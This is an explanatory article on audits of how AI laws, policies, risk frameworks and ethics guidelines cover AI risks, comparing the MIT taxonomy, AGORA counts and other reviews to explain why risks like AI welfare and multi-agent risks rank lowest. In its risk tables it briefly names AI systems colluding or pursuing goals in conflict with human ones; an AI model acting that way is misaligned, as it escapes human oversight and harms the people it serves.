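# AI risks that coverage audits repeatedly find neglected

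## What does an audit of AI risk coverage measure?

A coverage audit, also known as a gap analysis, measures which AI risks a set of documents, projects or tests addresses. The set may include laws, bills, guidelines, company policies, research papers or safety tests. Researchers check it against a list of risks, such as a model leaking medical records, helping a fraudster write convincing letters, or failing in a situation its makers never tested.

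Several groups have published coverage audits since 2024, and a few risks repeatedly rank near the bottom. They include risks from AI systems that interact with one another, the welfare of AI systems themselves, the pollution of the information ecosystem, the concentration of power and the devaluation of human work. The low rankings may mean that nobody is working on these risks, but counting documents is a fairly indirect way to find out. The meaning of a count depends on four things the auditors chose: the list of risk categories (the taxonomy), the collection of documents, the coder who reads each document and decides which risks it addresses, and the scoring rubric, the rule for what counts as addressing a risk.

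### The list of risks

Several audits share one taxonomy, which comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 74 published classifications of AI risk, pulled 1,725 entries out of them, and sorted the 1,506 that were clear enough into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. (Earlier versions had 23 subdomains; multi-agent risks came later.)

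The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction, which covers people relying on AI too much or handing it too many decisions; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The safety domain covers risks as different as unreliable software and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Seven of the 24 subdomains matter most for the question of neglect.

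| Subdomain | Domain | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Misinformation | Personalised AI-generated misinformation shuts people into filter bubbles and wears away their shared picture of reality. |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Human-computer interaction | People delegate key decisions to AI systems, or the systems make decisions that reduce human control. |
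| Power centralisation | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Those who own or can use powerful AI systems gather power and resources, and the benefits spread unfairly. |
| Devaluation of human effort | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | AI reproduces creative and inventive work, which unsettles the economies that rest on it and lowers the regard for human skill. |
| Competitive dynamics | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Companies or states race to build and deploy AI, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. |
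| AI welfare and rights | AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI systems might be sentient, which raises the question of how people should treat them. |
| Multi-agent risks | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Several AI systems interact and produce conflict, collusion or cascading failures. |

The scheme's categories partly reflect how the team built it. Slattery and colleagues tried to sort their collected risks under the six headings of a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models (AI systems that produce text). When risks did not fit, they changed the headings, and they repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. They added the safety domain and the subdomain for competitive dynamics to hold risks that had not fit. The team concedes that a starting framework acts as a "lens", and the effect shows in places. For example, AI welfare is largely a question about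 harm to AI systems, but the scheme puts it in a domain about AI systems failing.

A single reviewer coded each risk and put it in the one subdomain that seemed most relevant, even if it spanned several. The team has not formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The taxonomy also does not record how likely or severe a risk is. Each subdomain counts as one item however large the problem it covers, and a rank near the bottom of 24 depends partly on where the team drew the boundaries between subdomains. If the team had merged power centralisation with the devaluation of human effort, the merged subdomain would have scored at least as high as the better-covered of the two.

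### The documents

Auditors can apply such a list to almost any material. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, audits research papers from AI companies and universities. Audits of law and policy that use the MIT taxonomy mostly draw on AGORA, a collection that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps through its Emerging Technology Observatory.

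AGORA includes a document only if it directly and substantively addresses AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. It deliberately excludes general laws, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and the common law of torts (the judge-made rules on compensation for harm). For example, it omits the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, although the Act bears on racially discriminatory hiring algorithms, but it would include official guidance that applies the Act to AI. The *Documentation* explains that general laws are excluded for a practical reason, which is that there is no clear limit to which of them might affect AI. It also warns against treating the collection alone as a full picture of the rules in a given sector.

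AGORA also leans heavily towards the United States. Its curators aim to include every federal law and regulation on AI enacted or proposed since 2020, but add state and foreign documents as they come across them. An AGORA "document" may be only part of a law. For example, the curators split the AI provisions of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, an enormous statute mostly unrelated to AI, into separate entries.

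*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 US federal documents from this collection, all with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Each document counts equally, whether it is an enacted law or a proposal, a major executive order or a minor provision. For example, one document is an enacted section of a flood-forecasting law that concerns a hydrology research fellowship and lists AI as a possible research priority. It counts as a document that doesn't mention collusion among AI systems, though nobody would expect it to. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a measure of "documentary attention".

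### The coder and the rubric

According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the MIT and CSET researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to classify more than 950 documents against 24 risks. They chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small sample, particularly for rare risks. If a risk appears in one document in a hundred, a six-document trial will probably contain no example of it, and so can't show how reliably the model would detect it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group behind the project, reports that a systematic validation study is still under way and that its staff use spot-checks in the meantime.

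The model has made at least one known error, in the subdomain "governance failure," which covers rules and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. On an earlier page for the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the researchers admitted that the model had not interpreted the term well enough for them to use its high count. It probably confused governance failure with governance in general, which nearly every document in a collection of AI rules discusses. Under the scoring guide that Hung and colleagues print, a description of governance structures does not count unless the document explains how they might fail. Even so, governance failure has the second-highest number of mentions in their study, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative still warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that contain governance language.

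That bias inflates counts, so it cannot by itself explain why a risk's count is near zero. It can still lower a risk's rank by raising other risks' counts above its own.

The rubric scores a document's coverage of each risk from 1 to 3. A document gets a 1 if it does not mention the risk, and a 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. It gets a 3, which the researchers call "good coverage", if it describes comprehensive measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

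Other audits use different scoring standards. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a single-author essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 laws, policies and company frameworks from 0 to 3 on each of 29 kinds of risk, reserving the top score for documents that include a means of enforcement. A bill that describes careful procedures but no penalty could earn full marks under the MIT rubric and only a 2 in the essay. The essay's average score was 0.64, below the score for a bare mention of the risk. Such an average is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scorer required.

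### Breadth and depth

Hung and colleagues calculate two figures from the scores. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk (a score of 2 or 3). Depth is the share of those documents that describe concrete measures (a score of 3).

Take privacy, or more exactly the risk that AI systems leak or infer sensitive information about people. Of the 684 federal documents, 500 do not mention it, 136 mention it briefly and 48 describe measures against it. The two figures follow directly:

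- Breadth: (136 + 48) ÷ 684 = 184 ÷ 684 = 26.9%
- Depth: 48 ÷ 184 = 26.1%

The two percentages have different denominators and measure different things, so it is a coincidence that they nearly match. Multiplying them gives 7.0%, the share of all 684 documents that describe concrete privacy measures (48 ÷ 684). So roughly one federal AI document in four mentions privacy, and about one in fourteen describes concrete measures to protect it.

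Depth is less reliable when few documents mention a risk. If one of the 136 brief privacy mentions had been more detailed, the depth of privacy would have risen by about half a percentage point. For a risk with ten mentions, the same change moves depth by ten points. If no document mentions a risk, as with AI welfare in the federal study, depth is undefined because the denominator is zero. Hung and colleagues mark the subdomains with 34 or fewer mentions because of this problem. These include some of the risks most often described as neglected, for which breadth is a more reliable measure than depth.

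Documents like the hydrology fellowship lower the breadth of every risk they omit, so a breadth of 5% or 25% means little by itself. Comparing risks within one audit is safer, because all the percentages are based on the same 684 documents and these documents don't change the order of the risks.

### What "under-covered" can mean

People who call a risk under-covered may mean that few documents mention it, that documents mention it without proposing any measures, or that it gets less coverage than its seriousness warrants. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, privacy is among the five most-mentioned risks in the federal study, but nearly three-quarters of its mentions come without concrete measures.

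A document count can show directly that a risk is rarely mentioned. It can also show, less reliably, that documents mention a risk without including measures to address it. This covers only what is on paper, and Hung and colleagues note that their depth figure does not indicate whether a measure is technically feasible or works in practice. A count cannot show that a risk gets less coverage than it deserves, because that requires a separate estimate of how serious the risk is and a view of how much coverage a serious risk should get.

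The federal study includes an attempt at such a comparison. Its benchmark is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each of the 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. To get the divergence, they then subtract the sector's share of coverage, the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, if experts rate a sector's vulnerability to a risk at 4, which converts to 0.75, and 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

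The researchers present the composite scores only as a relative ranking of sectors. They say that the two quantities are not on a common scale and that most divergences come out positive because of how they are calculated. The divergence of 0.45 is therefore not the size of a gap in the law. It would fall to zero only if the sector appeared in three-quarters of all documents on the risk, and there is no reason why it should. Determining whether experts consider the rarely mentioned risks severe requires their ratings of the risks themselves.

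"Under-covered" is therefore best used to mean only that a risk's coverage is low in breadth or depth compared with the other risks in the same audit. It does not imply that anyone governs the risk badly.

### Three explanations of a low count

A low count may mean real neglect: the risk is serious, existing rules do not deal with it, and AI policymakers have not got round to it or have avoided it. The MIT researchers leaned towards this reading in the *AI Governance Map*, where they took the emphasis on model safety as a sign that legislators would put resources there rather than into "human centered risks", though they added that the whole field was new. Their later page is more cautious and lists possible reasons for a low count: how mature the topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks are available, and how directly the risk maps onto concepts that regulators already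 use. These reasons might explain a low count, but they do not excuse it, because a serious risk may be neglected for lack of a legal template.

The low count may instead be an artefact of the method. The taxonomy may define a risk so narrowly that related documents count towards a neighbouring subdomain. For example, a bill against election deepfakes may count towards disinformation campaigns but not information pollution. The collection may omit the places where people discuss the risk, or the language model may miss the risk when a document describes it in unfamiliar words. If the method is responsible, the gap should shrink or move when auditors change the taxonomy, the documents or the coder. A gap that persists through these changes is harder to dismiss if the audits are independent of one another, but many are not.

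The remaining possibility is that the risk is absent for a good reason. Other rules may already cover it, and AGORA would not show them because its curators exclude general law. Competition law, for instance, might restrain some concentrations of power without mentioning AI. To show that another rule covers the risk, someone has to find one that applies and check that it reaches the harm in question. Alternatively, policymakers may have considered the risk and ranked it below others. This is harder to establish from documents, because a legislature that considered a risk and set it aside may leave no more record of it than one that never thought of it.

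## Which risks come out lowest in audits built on the MIT taxonomy?

AI welfare and multi-agent risks receive the least coverage in all three main audits built on the MIT taxonomy. The other neglected risks vary with the type of document audited. General lists of AI risks often include power concentration but seldom include competitive dynamics, and the pattern is nearly reversed in US federal documents on AI.

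### Published risk frameworks

The earliest audit was a by-product of building the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues collected published classifications of AI risks, which they call frameworks, and counted how many include at least one risk from each subdomain. A single line in a list is enough to count, so the standard is easy to meet.

The first edition, published in 2024, covered 43 frameworks and more than 700 risks. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, AI welfare appeared in 2% of the frameworks, or one framework. Information pollution and competitive dynamics each appeared in 12%, or five frameworks. By comparison, unfair discrimination appeared in 63%.

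The average framework covered 34% of the 23 subdomains, and the most comprehensive, by Gabriel and colleagues, covered 70%. The average subdomain therefore appeared in 34% of the frameworks, so it is normal for an AI risk to be absent from most of them. But information pollution and competitive dynamics appeared only about a third as often as the average risk, and AI welfare appeared far less often than that.

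The 2026 edition, published in the journal *Patterns*, covers 31 more frameworks.

| Risk | 2024 edition (43 frameworks) | 2026 edition (74 frameworks) |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | no such category | 7% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12% | 16% |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 21% |
| Compromise of privacy | 61% | 56% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 63% |

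The median framework still covers only about a third of the subdomains (8 of 24), and no framework covers all of them. The highest count has risen to 20, in a 2024 framework by Gipiškis and colleagues.

The share for competitive dynamics changed the most, rising from 12% to 21%, which means roughly three in ten of the 31 added frameworks included it. At least part of the increase comes from which documents people recommended, though growing concern about an AI race may also have contributed. The original 43 frameworks came mostly from a systematic search, whereas the later 31 came from recommendations by experts and other readers. Some of the added frameworks that mention competitive dynamics date from 2022 and 2023, so they already existed when the first edition came out.

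The number of frameworks that include AI welfare rose from one to two. One is a 2016 framework by Meek and colleagues, and the other is a 2025 framework whose lead author, Risto Uuk, is also a co-author of the Repository. The 3% figure is low partly because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that deal with only one category of risk, so a paper devoted entirely to AI welfare can't count, however influential it is. The figure measures how often general lists of AI risks include the treatment of AI systems, not how much has been written about the subject.

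The 7% for multi-agent risks is harder to interpret. It represents five frameworks, all added after the first edition. The first edition had no category for multi-agent risks, so the coders would have had to file any they found under another heading. Unless they later recoded the older frameworks, the count is too low. On the other hand, one of the five is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) by Hammond and colleagues, which covers no other subdomain and seems to fit poorly with the rule against single-risk documents. Without it, the share would be about 5%.

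Risks can also be counted by individual entries instead of whole frameworks. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries in the database, the same share as false information or the loss of human agency, because a few frameworks break them down into many separate risks. Competitive dynamics, by contrast, appears in 21% of frameworks but accounts for only 1% of entries, so most frameworks that include it cover it only briefly. AI welfare is last on both counts, with less than 1% of entries.

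### Laws and policies in AGORA

CSET reported that the three least-covered risks in the October 2025 pilot of the MIT and Georgetown mapping of AGORA were AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort.

The April 2026 update covered over 1,000 documents, according to CSET's announcement. A summary of the CSET collaboration says the researchers also replaced a five-point scoring scale with the current three-point one, which they considered more reliable, and rewrote the model's instructions because it had been scoring too confidently. In the current results, which use a snapshot of AGORA from 23 March 2026, the same three risks rank lowest, followed by power centralisation and environmental harm.

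The same three risks ranked lowest after the scoring scale changed, which matters because a five-point scale gives a model more room for arbitrary distinctions. This is a fairly mild test, though, since the taxonomy and most of the documents stayed the same. The published summaries rank the risks without giving counts, so they don't show whether the fifth-lowest risk is far below the sixth or almost level with it.

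An older results page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the wrong number for the fifth of the least-covered risks. It lists the risk as "3.2 (Environmental Harm)", but in the MIT taxonomy 3.2 is information pollution and environmental harm is 6.6. Anyone who went by the number would conclude that information pollution was in the bottom five. The Initiative's newer page uses names without numbers and lists environmental harm fifth, with the other four risks unchanged.

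The model is known to overstate governance failure, but this mostly affects the top of the ranking. The newer page puts governance failure back among the five most-covered risks without repeating the older page's specific warning about it. Removing governance failure from the ranking would not change the order of the risks at the bottom.

### US federal documents

Hung and colleagues published the actual counts for the 684 federal documents in AGORA in September 2026. They took their scores from the MIT and Georgetown mapping, so their paper examines about two-thirds of the same data in more detail but does not independently check it. Any errors the model made in scoring those documents are also in the federal figures.

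The table lists the nine risks most relevant here, with system security, the most-mentioned risk, for contrast. The last column repeats the 2026 share of published risk frameworks.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with concrete measures | Depth | Share of risk frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | undefined | 3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% | 7% |
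| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.0% | 32% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% | 41% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% | 38% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 41 | 6.0% | 12 | 29.3% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% | 21% |
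| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% | 34% |

Classification errors like the two below can change the lowest counts a lot but barely change their rank. If the model wrongly flagged multi-agent risks in 1% of the documents, that would produce about seven false mentions, and the published count is nine. If it instead missed half of the real mentions, the true count would be 18, but multi-agent risks would still be among the four least-mentioned risks.

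The ranking is less reliable above the lowest places. Inequality, environmental harm and information pollution have between 36 and 41 mentions each, and exposure to toxic content and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones have 38 each. The order of these five could change if the model had classified a handful of documents differently. AI systems with conflicting goals are a central worry of AI safety research and appear in 49% of risk frameworks, so they are not usually called neglected, yet federal documents mention them about as rarely as environmental harm.

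Risks mentioned in similar numbers of documents can differ in depth, the share of those documents that contain concrete measures. Few federal documents mention information pollution, but 12 of the 41 that do contain concrete measures, a higher proportion than for system security. Toxic content has the highest depth of any risk, at 44.7%. By contrast, only two of the 38 documents on environmental harm contain concrete measures, and none of the 16 on the devaluation of human effort do. A legislator looking for a model provision could draw on 17 documents for toxic content but only one for power centralisation.

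Among documents with concrete measures, the five least covered risks are AI welfare and the devaluation of human effort (no documents), power centralisation and multi-agent risks (one each), and environmental harm (two). The same five come last in AGORA as a whole. In a count of mentions, inequality replaces environmental harm in the bottom five, with two fewer documents.

The paper also mislabels two risks. In the MIT taxonomy, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and scams. Hung and colleagues swap the names, and their appendix describes each risk under the other's name, so it's unclear which has 160 mentions and which has 112. Both counts are far from the bottom, so the swap doesn't affect the question of neglect, but anyone who quotes either figure should check the underlying data first.

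### Where the frameworks and the federal documents disagree

Competitive dynamics is the clearest reversal, ranking 20th of the 24 risks in published frameworks but fourth in federal documents. Only system security, governance failure and the unreliability of AI systems get more federal mentions, and the governance-failure count is suspect. Of the 251 documents that mention competitive dynamics, only 41 describe measures against it. These counts don't show whether the rest warn of a race or mainly urge the United States to win one.

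Competitive dynamics may rank high only in federal documents. It isn't among the five most-covered risks in AGORA as a whole, even though federal documents make up most of that collection. State laws and other non-federal documents probably mention it much less, unless coverage on the MIT page requires more than a mention.

Several other risks rank lower in the federal documents than in the frameworks. Power centralisation falls from eighth to 21st, inequality and job quality from seventh to 20th, and environmental harm from ninth to a tie for 17th. The devaluation of human effort, already below the middle of the frameworks' ranking at 16th, drops to 22nd. General lists of AI risks often include socioeconomic harms, and at least one appears in 77% of the frameworks. Slattery and colleagues hope their review will reduce duplicated work, such as new taxonomies of socioeconomic and environmental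 harms.

Across all 24 risks, the number of frameworks that include a risk is only weakly related to the number of federal documents that mention it. The rank correlation is about 0.2, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Without AI welfare and multi-agent risks, it drops to roughly zero.

Claims that a risk is neglected often don't say by whom, and the answer can differ between federal AI policy and the risk literature. Power centralisation is rare in federal policy but standard in the literature. Information pollution is rare in both, though it ranks closer to the bottom in the literature, where only AI welfare and multi-agent risks appear in fewer frameworks. Unequal performance across groups appears in the same number of frameworks as information pollution. Competitive dynamics can be called neglected in the frameworks, but hardly in federal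 documents if neglect means going unmentioned.

### How the auditors explain the gaps

Hung and colleagues give different reasons for different risks. They describe power centralisation, inequality, the devaluation of human effort and environmental harm as normative or distributive issues, meaning questions about values or about who should gain or lose. The relevant parties find it hard to agree on these, and the size of the threat is hard to assess because it affects so many people. Multi-agent risks are new and highly technical. The law is still unsettled on what contractual obligations AI agents create and who is responsible for the harm they cause, which leaves policymakers with little to build on.

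The MIT AI Risk Initiative thinks a risk gets better coverage if it matches an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security. More documents mention these risks, and they are likely to give operational detail. Gaps tend to appear where a harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

The explanation based on values does not fit unfair discrimination well. Few subjects are more normative or distributive, yet 87 federal documents mention discrimination by AI systems and 37 of them describe concrete measures, one of the highest depths in the study. An existing regulatory category explains this better, because the United States has decades of civil rights law to draw on. But environmental protection and employment are also old, heavily regulated fields, and the corresponding AI risks still get little attention. Privacy and system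 security, the study's own examples of established categories, are mentioned often but have depths of only 26% and 22%, both lower than that of information pollution. An established category seems to help a risk get mentioned more than it helps it get detailed treatment.

The brevity of most documents may also be deliberate. Hung and colleagues suggest that some policymakers may want to keep rules flexible, avoid overlap with existing regulation, or proceed cautiously because they lack technical expertise. A less charitable explanation is what they call symbolic governance, in which a document acknowledges a risk but sets no enforceable terms. They say that length and detail alone can't show whether this is happening.

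They also worry about speed, since several of the enacted documents took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. That concern is reasonable for a fast-changing problem like multi-agent risks, but none of the three examples shows Congress taking too long over a safeguard against one of the thinly covered risks. The longest delay, 664 days, was for the flood-forecasting law with the hydrology fellowship. The other two were for a law on AI training for government procurement staff (445 days) and a section of an anti-trafficking law (435 days).

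The paper cautions that its findings do not necessarily show that any risk or sector is inadequately governed, because protection may also come from general laws, sector-specific rules, state and local measures or private standards. It adds that extensive coverage does not guarantee that governance works. The first caveat probably matters most for environmental harm and job quality. Air-quality rules apply to a data centre's generators, and wage law applies to the people who label training data, whether or not those laws mention AI. AGORA excludes such laws, so a count of 36 or 38 documents is very weak evidence of how much protection exists.

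## Do audits with other category lists find the same gaps?

Audits that did not use the MIT taxonomy find some of the same gaps. They also find little coverage of harms to workers, and two older reviews of ethics guidelines found little about AI's harm to the environment. These audits could hardly have found several of the other gaps, because none of them has a category for AI welfare or multi-agent risks.

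### A matrix of 21 governance documents

Covi Franklin's essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, published in April 2026, comes closest to repeating the MIT audits with a different list. Franklin chose 21 documents for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI systems. They include the EU's AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the Bletchley Declaration (a joint statement by governments) and the safety frameworks of three AI companies. Each document received a score for each of 29 kinds of risk, and only enforceable provisions earned the top score of 3. The 609 scores average 0.64.

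The 29 kinds of risk fall into eight domains. The table gives the average for each domain and the essay's figures for two company frameworks.

| Domain | All 21 documents | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 | – | – |
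| Information and epistemic | 0.62 | – | – |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 | – | – |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The two lowest domains are consistent with the MIT-based audits, in which inequality, job quality and the devaluation of human effort also rank low. The order of these two domains isn't meaningful, because their averages (0.30 and 0.35) are so close. If every domain had the same number of subcategories, each average would rest on about 76 scores, and the two totals would differ by about four points, compared with about 56 points between economic risks and alignment.

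Power and information don't score especially low. The governance domain, which includes regulatory capture and the concentration of AI among a few labs, has the second-highest average, and the information domain is close to the overall average. But each domain combines several risks, so power concentration could still score close to zero within a domain whose average is fairly high.

Franklin also lists examples from eleven subcategories that score near zero across all 21 documents. Some of them are remedies more than risks, such as "crisis coordination mechanisms" or "macroprudential AI regulation" (rules that protect the whole economy, like those that limit risk across the banking system). A document can treat labour disruption as a serious problem and still score zero there because it doesn't propose such rules.

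#### Does coverage follow institutional capability?

Franklin argues that coverage depends on what institutions can already do rather than on the size of the risk. AI companies already run safety evaluations, hire people to attack their models and publish documentation, so a rule about alignment can require more of the same. Addressing labour displacement requires labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, and nobody has set up a way for them to do so.

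This claim is plausible, and it resembles the MIT AI Risk Initiative's view that a risk gets more coverage if it fits an established regulatory category. But the matrix supports only half of the claim, because it doesn't include estimates of how serious each risk is and so can't show that coverage fails to follow seriousness.

The choice of documents also matters, since a collection picked for its relevance to the most advanced AI will tend to discuss alignment. Without the two company frameworks in the table, the average for alignment and control would fall from 1.04 to about 0.91, which is still the highest. The average for economic risks would barely move, so the bottom of the ranking doesn't depend on these two companies.

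OpenAI's framework scores 2.0 on security and conflict, while the EU AI Act scores only 0.5. On alignment, the Act scores 1.3, again well below Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Franklin thinks the companies' strong scores in these areas create a false impression of broad coverage, because companies write detailed rules for risks that overlap with their commercial interests and ignore those they contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses.

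Company self-interest explains the scores less well than the essay suggests. Anthropic's 0.3 on economic risks is the same as the average for all 21 documents, and both companies score above average in the domain that includes lab concentration. Governments also leave out economic risks, although they don't have a company's obvious reasons to avoid writing rules against its own market power.

#### One person's scores

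Franklin scored the documents alone and gives no measure of how often another reader would agree with the scores. The scores and supporting excerpts are public, though, and Franklin invites corrections. Franklin also concedes that the scale doesn't distinguish well-drafted provisions from poorly drafted ones.

The essay contradicts itself on company scores. It says that no voluntary or corporate document scores a 3 on any subcategory, which would limit a company framework's average in any domain to 2.0. But it also reports that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks average 2.3 in two domains each. Either some company provisions earned a 3, or the averages are wrong.

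The headline finding that documents leave 58% of cells "not addressed" also needs careful interpretation. The figure is for whole domains. A document's score for a domain is usually a fraction like 0.3, and the essay doesn't explain how it sorts these fractions into four levels. Some of the cells counted as "not addressed" may therefore belong to documents that mention one risk in a domain and omit the rest.

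None of this would move economic risks from last place to the middle, but it does make small differences between domains, or between two companies, hard to trust.

### Reviews of ethics guidelines

Researchers were counting what AI documents leave out well before the MIT taxonomy appeared in 2024. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of ethics guidelines, and several reviews compared them. These reviews mostly count principles, such as fairness or privacy, and a principle that few guidelines mention is only a rough sign of a neglected risk.

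Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 guidelines and drew 11 principles from the texts themselves. Transparency appears in 73 guidelines and justice or fairness in 68. The least common principles are sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Guidelines that mention solidarity mostly discuss the labour market, calling for a strong safety net and for sharing the gains from AI. Jobin and colleagues thought sustainability and solidarity might be "flying under the radar" of mainstream AI ethics.

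This review has no separate principle for power concentration. Reducing it appears under beneficence, the duty to do good, as one suggested way to promote good. AI welfare has no separate principle either, although according to one guideline, AI should benefit "all sentient creatures".

Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compares 21 guidelines and normally counts a topic only if a guideline gives it at least a paragraph. (A later version covers 22, the number given in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summary.) Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 guidelines, the future of employment in eight, and the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling, in one.

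Hagendorff also checked the guidelines for topics he knew from elsewhere. None of the 21 discusses machine consciousness or existential threats from AI, and hardly any discuss automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud. He therefore found much the same gap on AI welfare as the first MIT count, five years earlier and with a different list.

He thought the guidelines omitted existential threats because most came from people with a technical background, and "real" experts regarded strong AI as rather absurd. He suggested that the same might hold for machine consciousness. Coverage of the two topics has since diverged. In Franklin's matrix, long-term and existential risks score slightly above average and alignment scores highest, while the US federal documents on AI still don't mention AI welfare. The comparison is loose because the documents and scoring rules differ, but a topic missing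 in 2019 could clearly gain coverage later.

Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics are ones that engineers have technical fixes for, such as tools that detect bias or protect personal data. Franklin made a similar argument seven years later. This doesn't fully explain the coverage in either case, since 15 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines discuss the common good, sustainability or well-being, which no software tool delivers.

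#### The same guidelines under two lists

Comparing these two reviews is an unusually direct way to test how much the category list matters, because they largely cover the same texts. Of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed, 19 are also among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues examined, some in a different version. The exceptions are the OECD and Beijing principles.

Hagendorff found solidarity in ten guidelines, nearly half of those reviewed. Even if both exceptions are among the ten, the other eight are in the shared group, yet Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in only six of all 84 documents, fewer than any other principle on their list. The counts probably differ because Hagendorff's heading combines solidarity with inclusion and social cohesion, whereas Jobin and colleagues count inclusion as part of justice.

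#### Larger samples with inherited lists

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, expanded the sample to 200 documents from 37 countries. They objected that earlier reviews had filtered guidelines by popularity and had not released their data. Their sample is much broader, but their category list is less independent of earlier work, because they started with 17 principles from previous reviews. The list includes sustainability, solidarity and dignity.

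AI sentience isn't on the starting list. Corrêa and colleagues mention it, along with superintelligence and extinction, as one sign that a document is mainly concerned with the long term. A document about the moral status of AI systems and one about AI killing everyone would both count as long-term, so this label can't show how rare documents about moral status are.

Some comparisons of AI rules can't reveal neglected risks. *AI Regulation Map*, for example, scores 196 countries on five dimensions, none of which is a kind of risk. The dimensions include how strictly countries enforce rules and who shapes policy.

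### A list built from the rules themselves

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The government policies come from the EU, the United States and China. The company policies are mostly acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. The researchers read every line themselves and avoided language models because they might invent content, so this list is free of the errors that the MIT project's model may have made.

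The researchers found 314 risks and arranged them in four levels. The number of entries on a topic is a poor measure of how much attention it gets. Privacy has 72 entries because the researchers combined each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, and discrimination has 60 for a similar reason. The 45 categories at the third level are better for comparison.

"Disempowering Workers" is the only one of the 45 categories missing from every company policy. It covers weaker workers' rights, worse jobs, excessive surveillance at work and harmful disruption of the labour force. The EU's and China's rules don't include these risks either. The category exists only because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentions them, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

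This is good evidence that rules on AI contain little about workers. It is weaker evidence about the companies, because an acceptable-use policy typically covers misuse by customers, such as writing malware, and is unlikely to forbid them from employing fewer accountants.

The finding also shows a weakness of building a list from the documents under study. If the researchers had left out the executive order, the list would not have included the category, and the audit would have missed the gap. A risk that no document names can't appear in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. Its 16 second-level headings include child harm and defamation, but none is about AI welfare, interacting AI systems, an AI race or the environment.

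The category closest to economic power is "Unfair Market Practices". Only two companies, the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Baidu, cover it in their policies, but all three jurisdictions cover it in their rules. So on this list, governments address part of the issue of power, at least in their written rules.

A law may mention a category without binding anyone, though. The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) together refer to 23 of the 45 categories, counting their non-binding preambles, but the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven. The paper's smaller counts need some caution, because it gives the number of categories in the executive order as 16 in one place and 20 in another, and it says all three jurisdictions share seven categories but lists ten.

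### Environmental harm under different lists

Environmental harm is among the five least-covered risks in AGORA. It makes a good test because the 2019 reviews had categories for it that were not based on MIT's. The reviews' results vary widely with the wording of the category.

| Review | Category | Guidelines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 of 21 (71%) |
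| Jobin and colleagues | Sustainability | 14 of 84 (17%) |
| Hagendorff | Hidden costs, including energy and resources | 1 of 21 (5%) |

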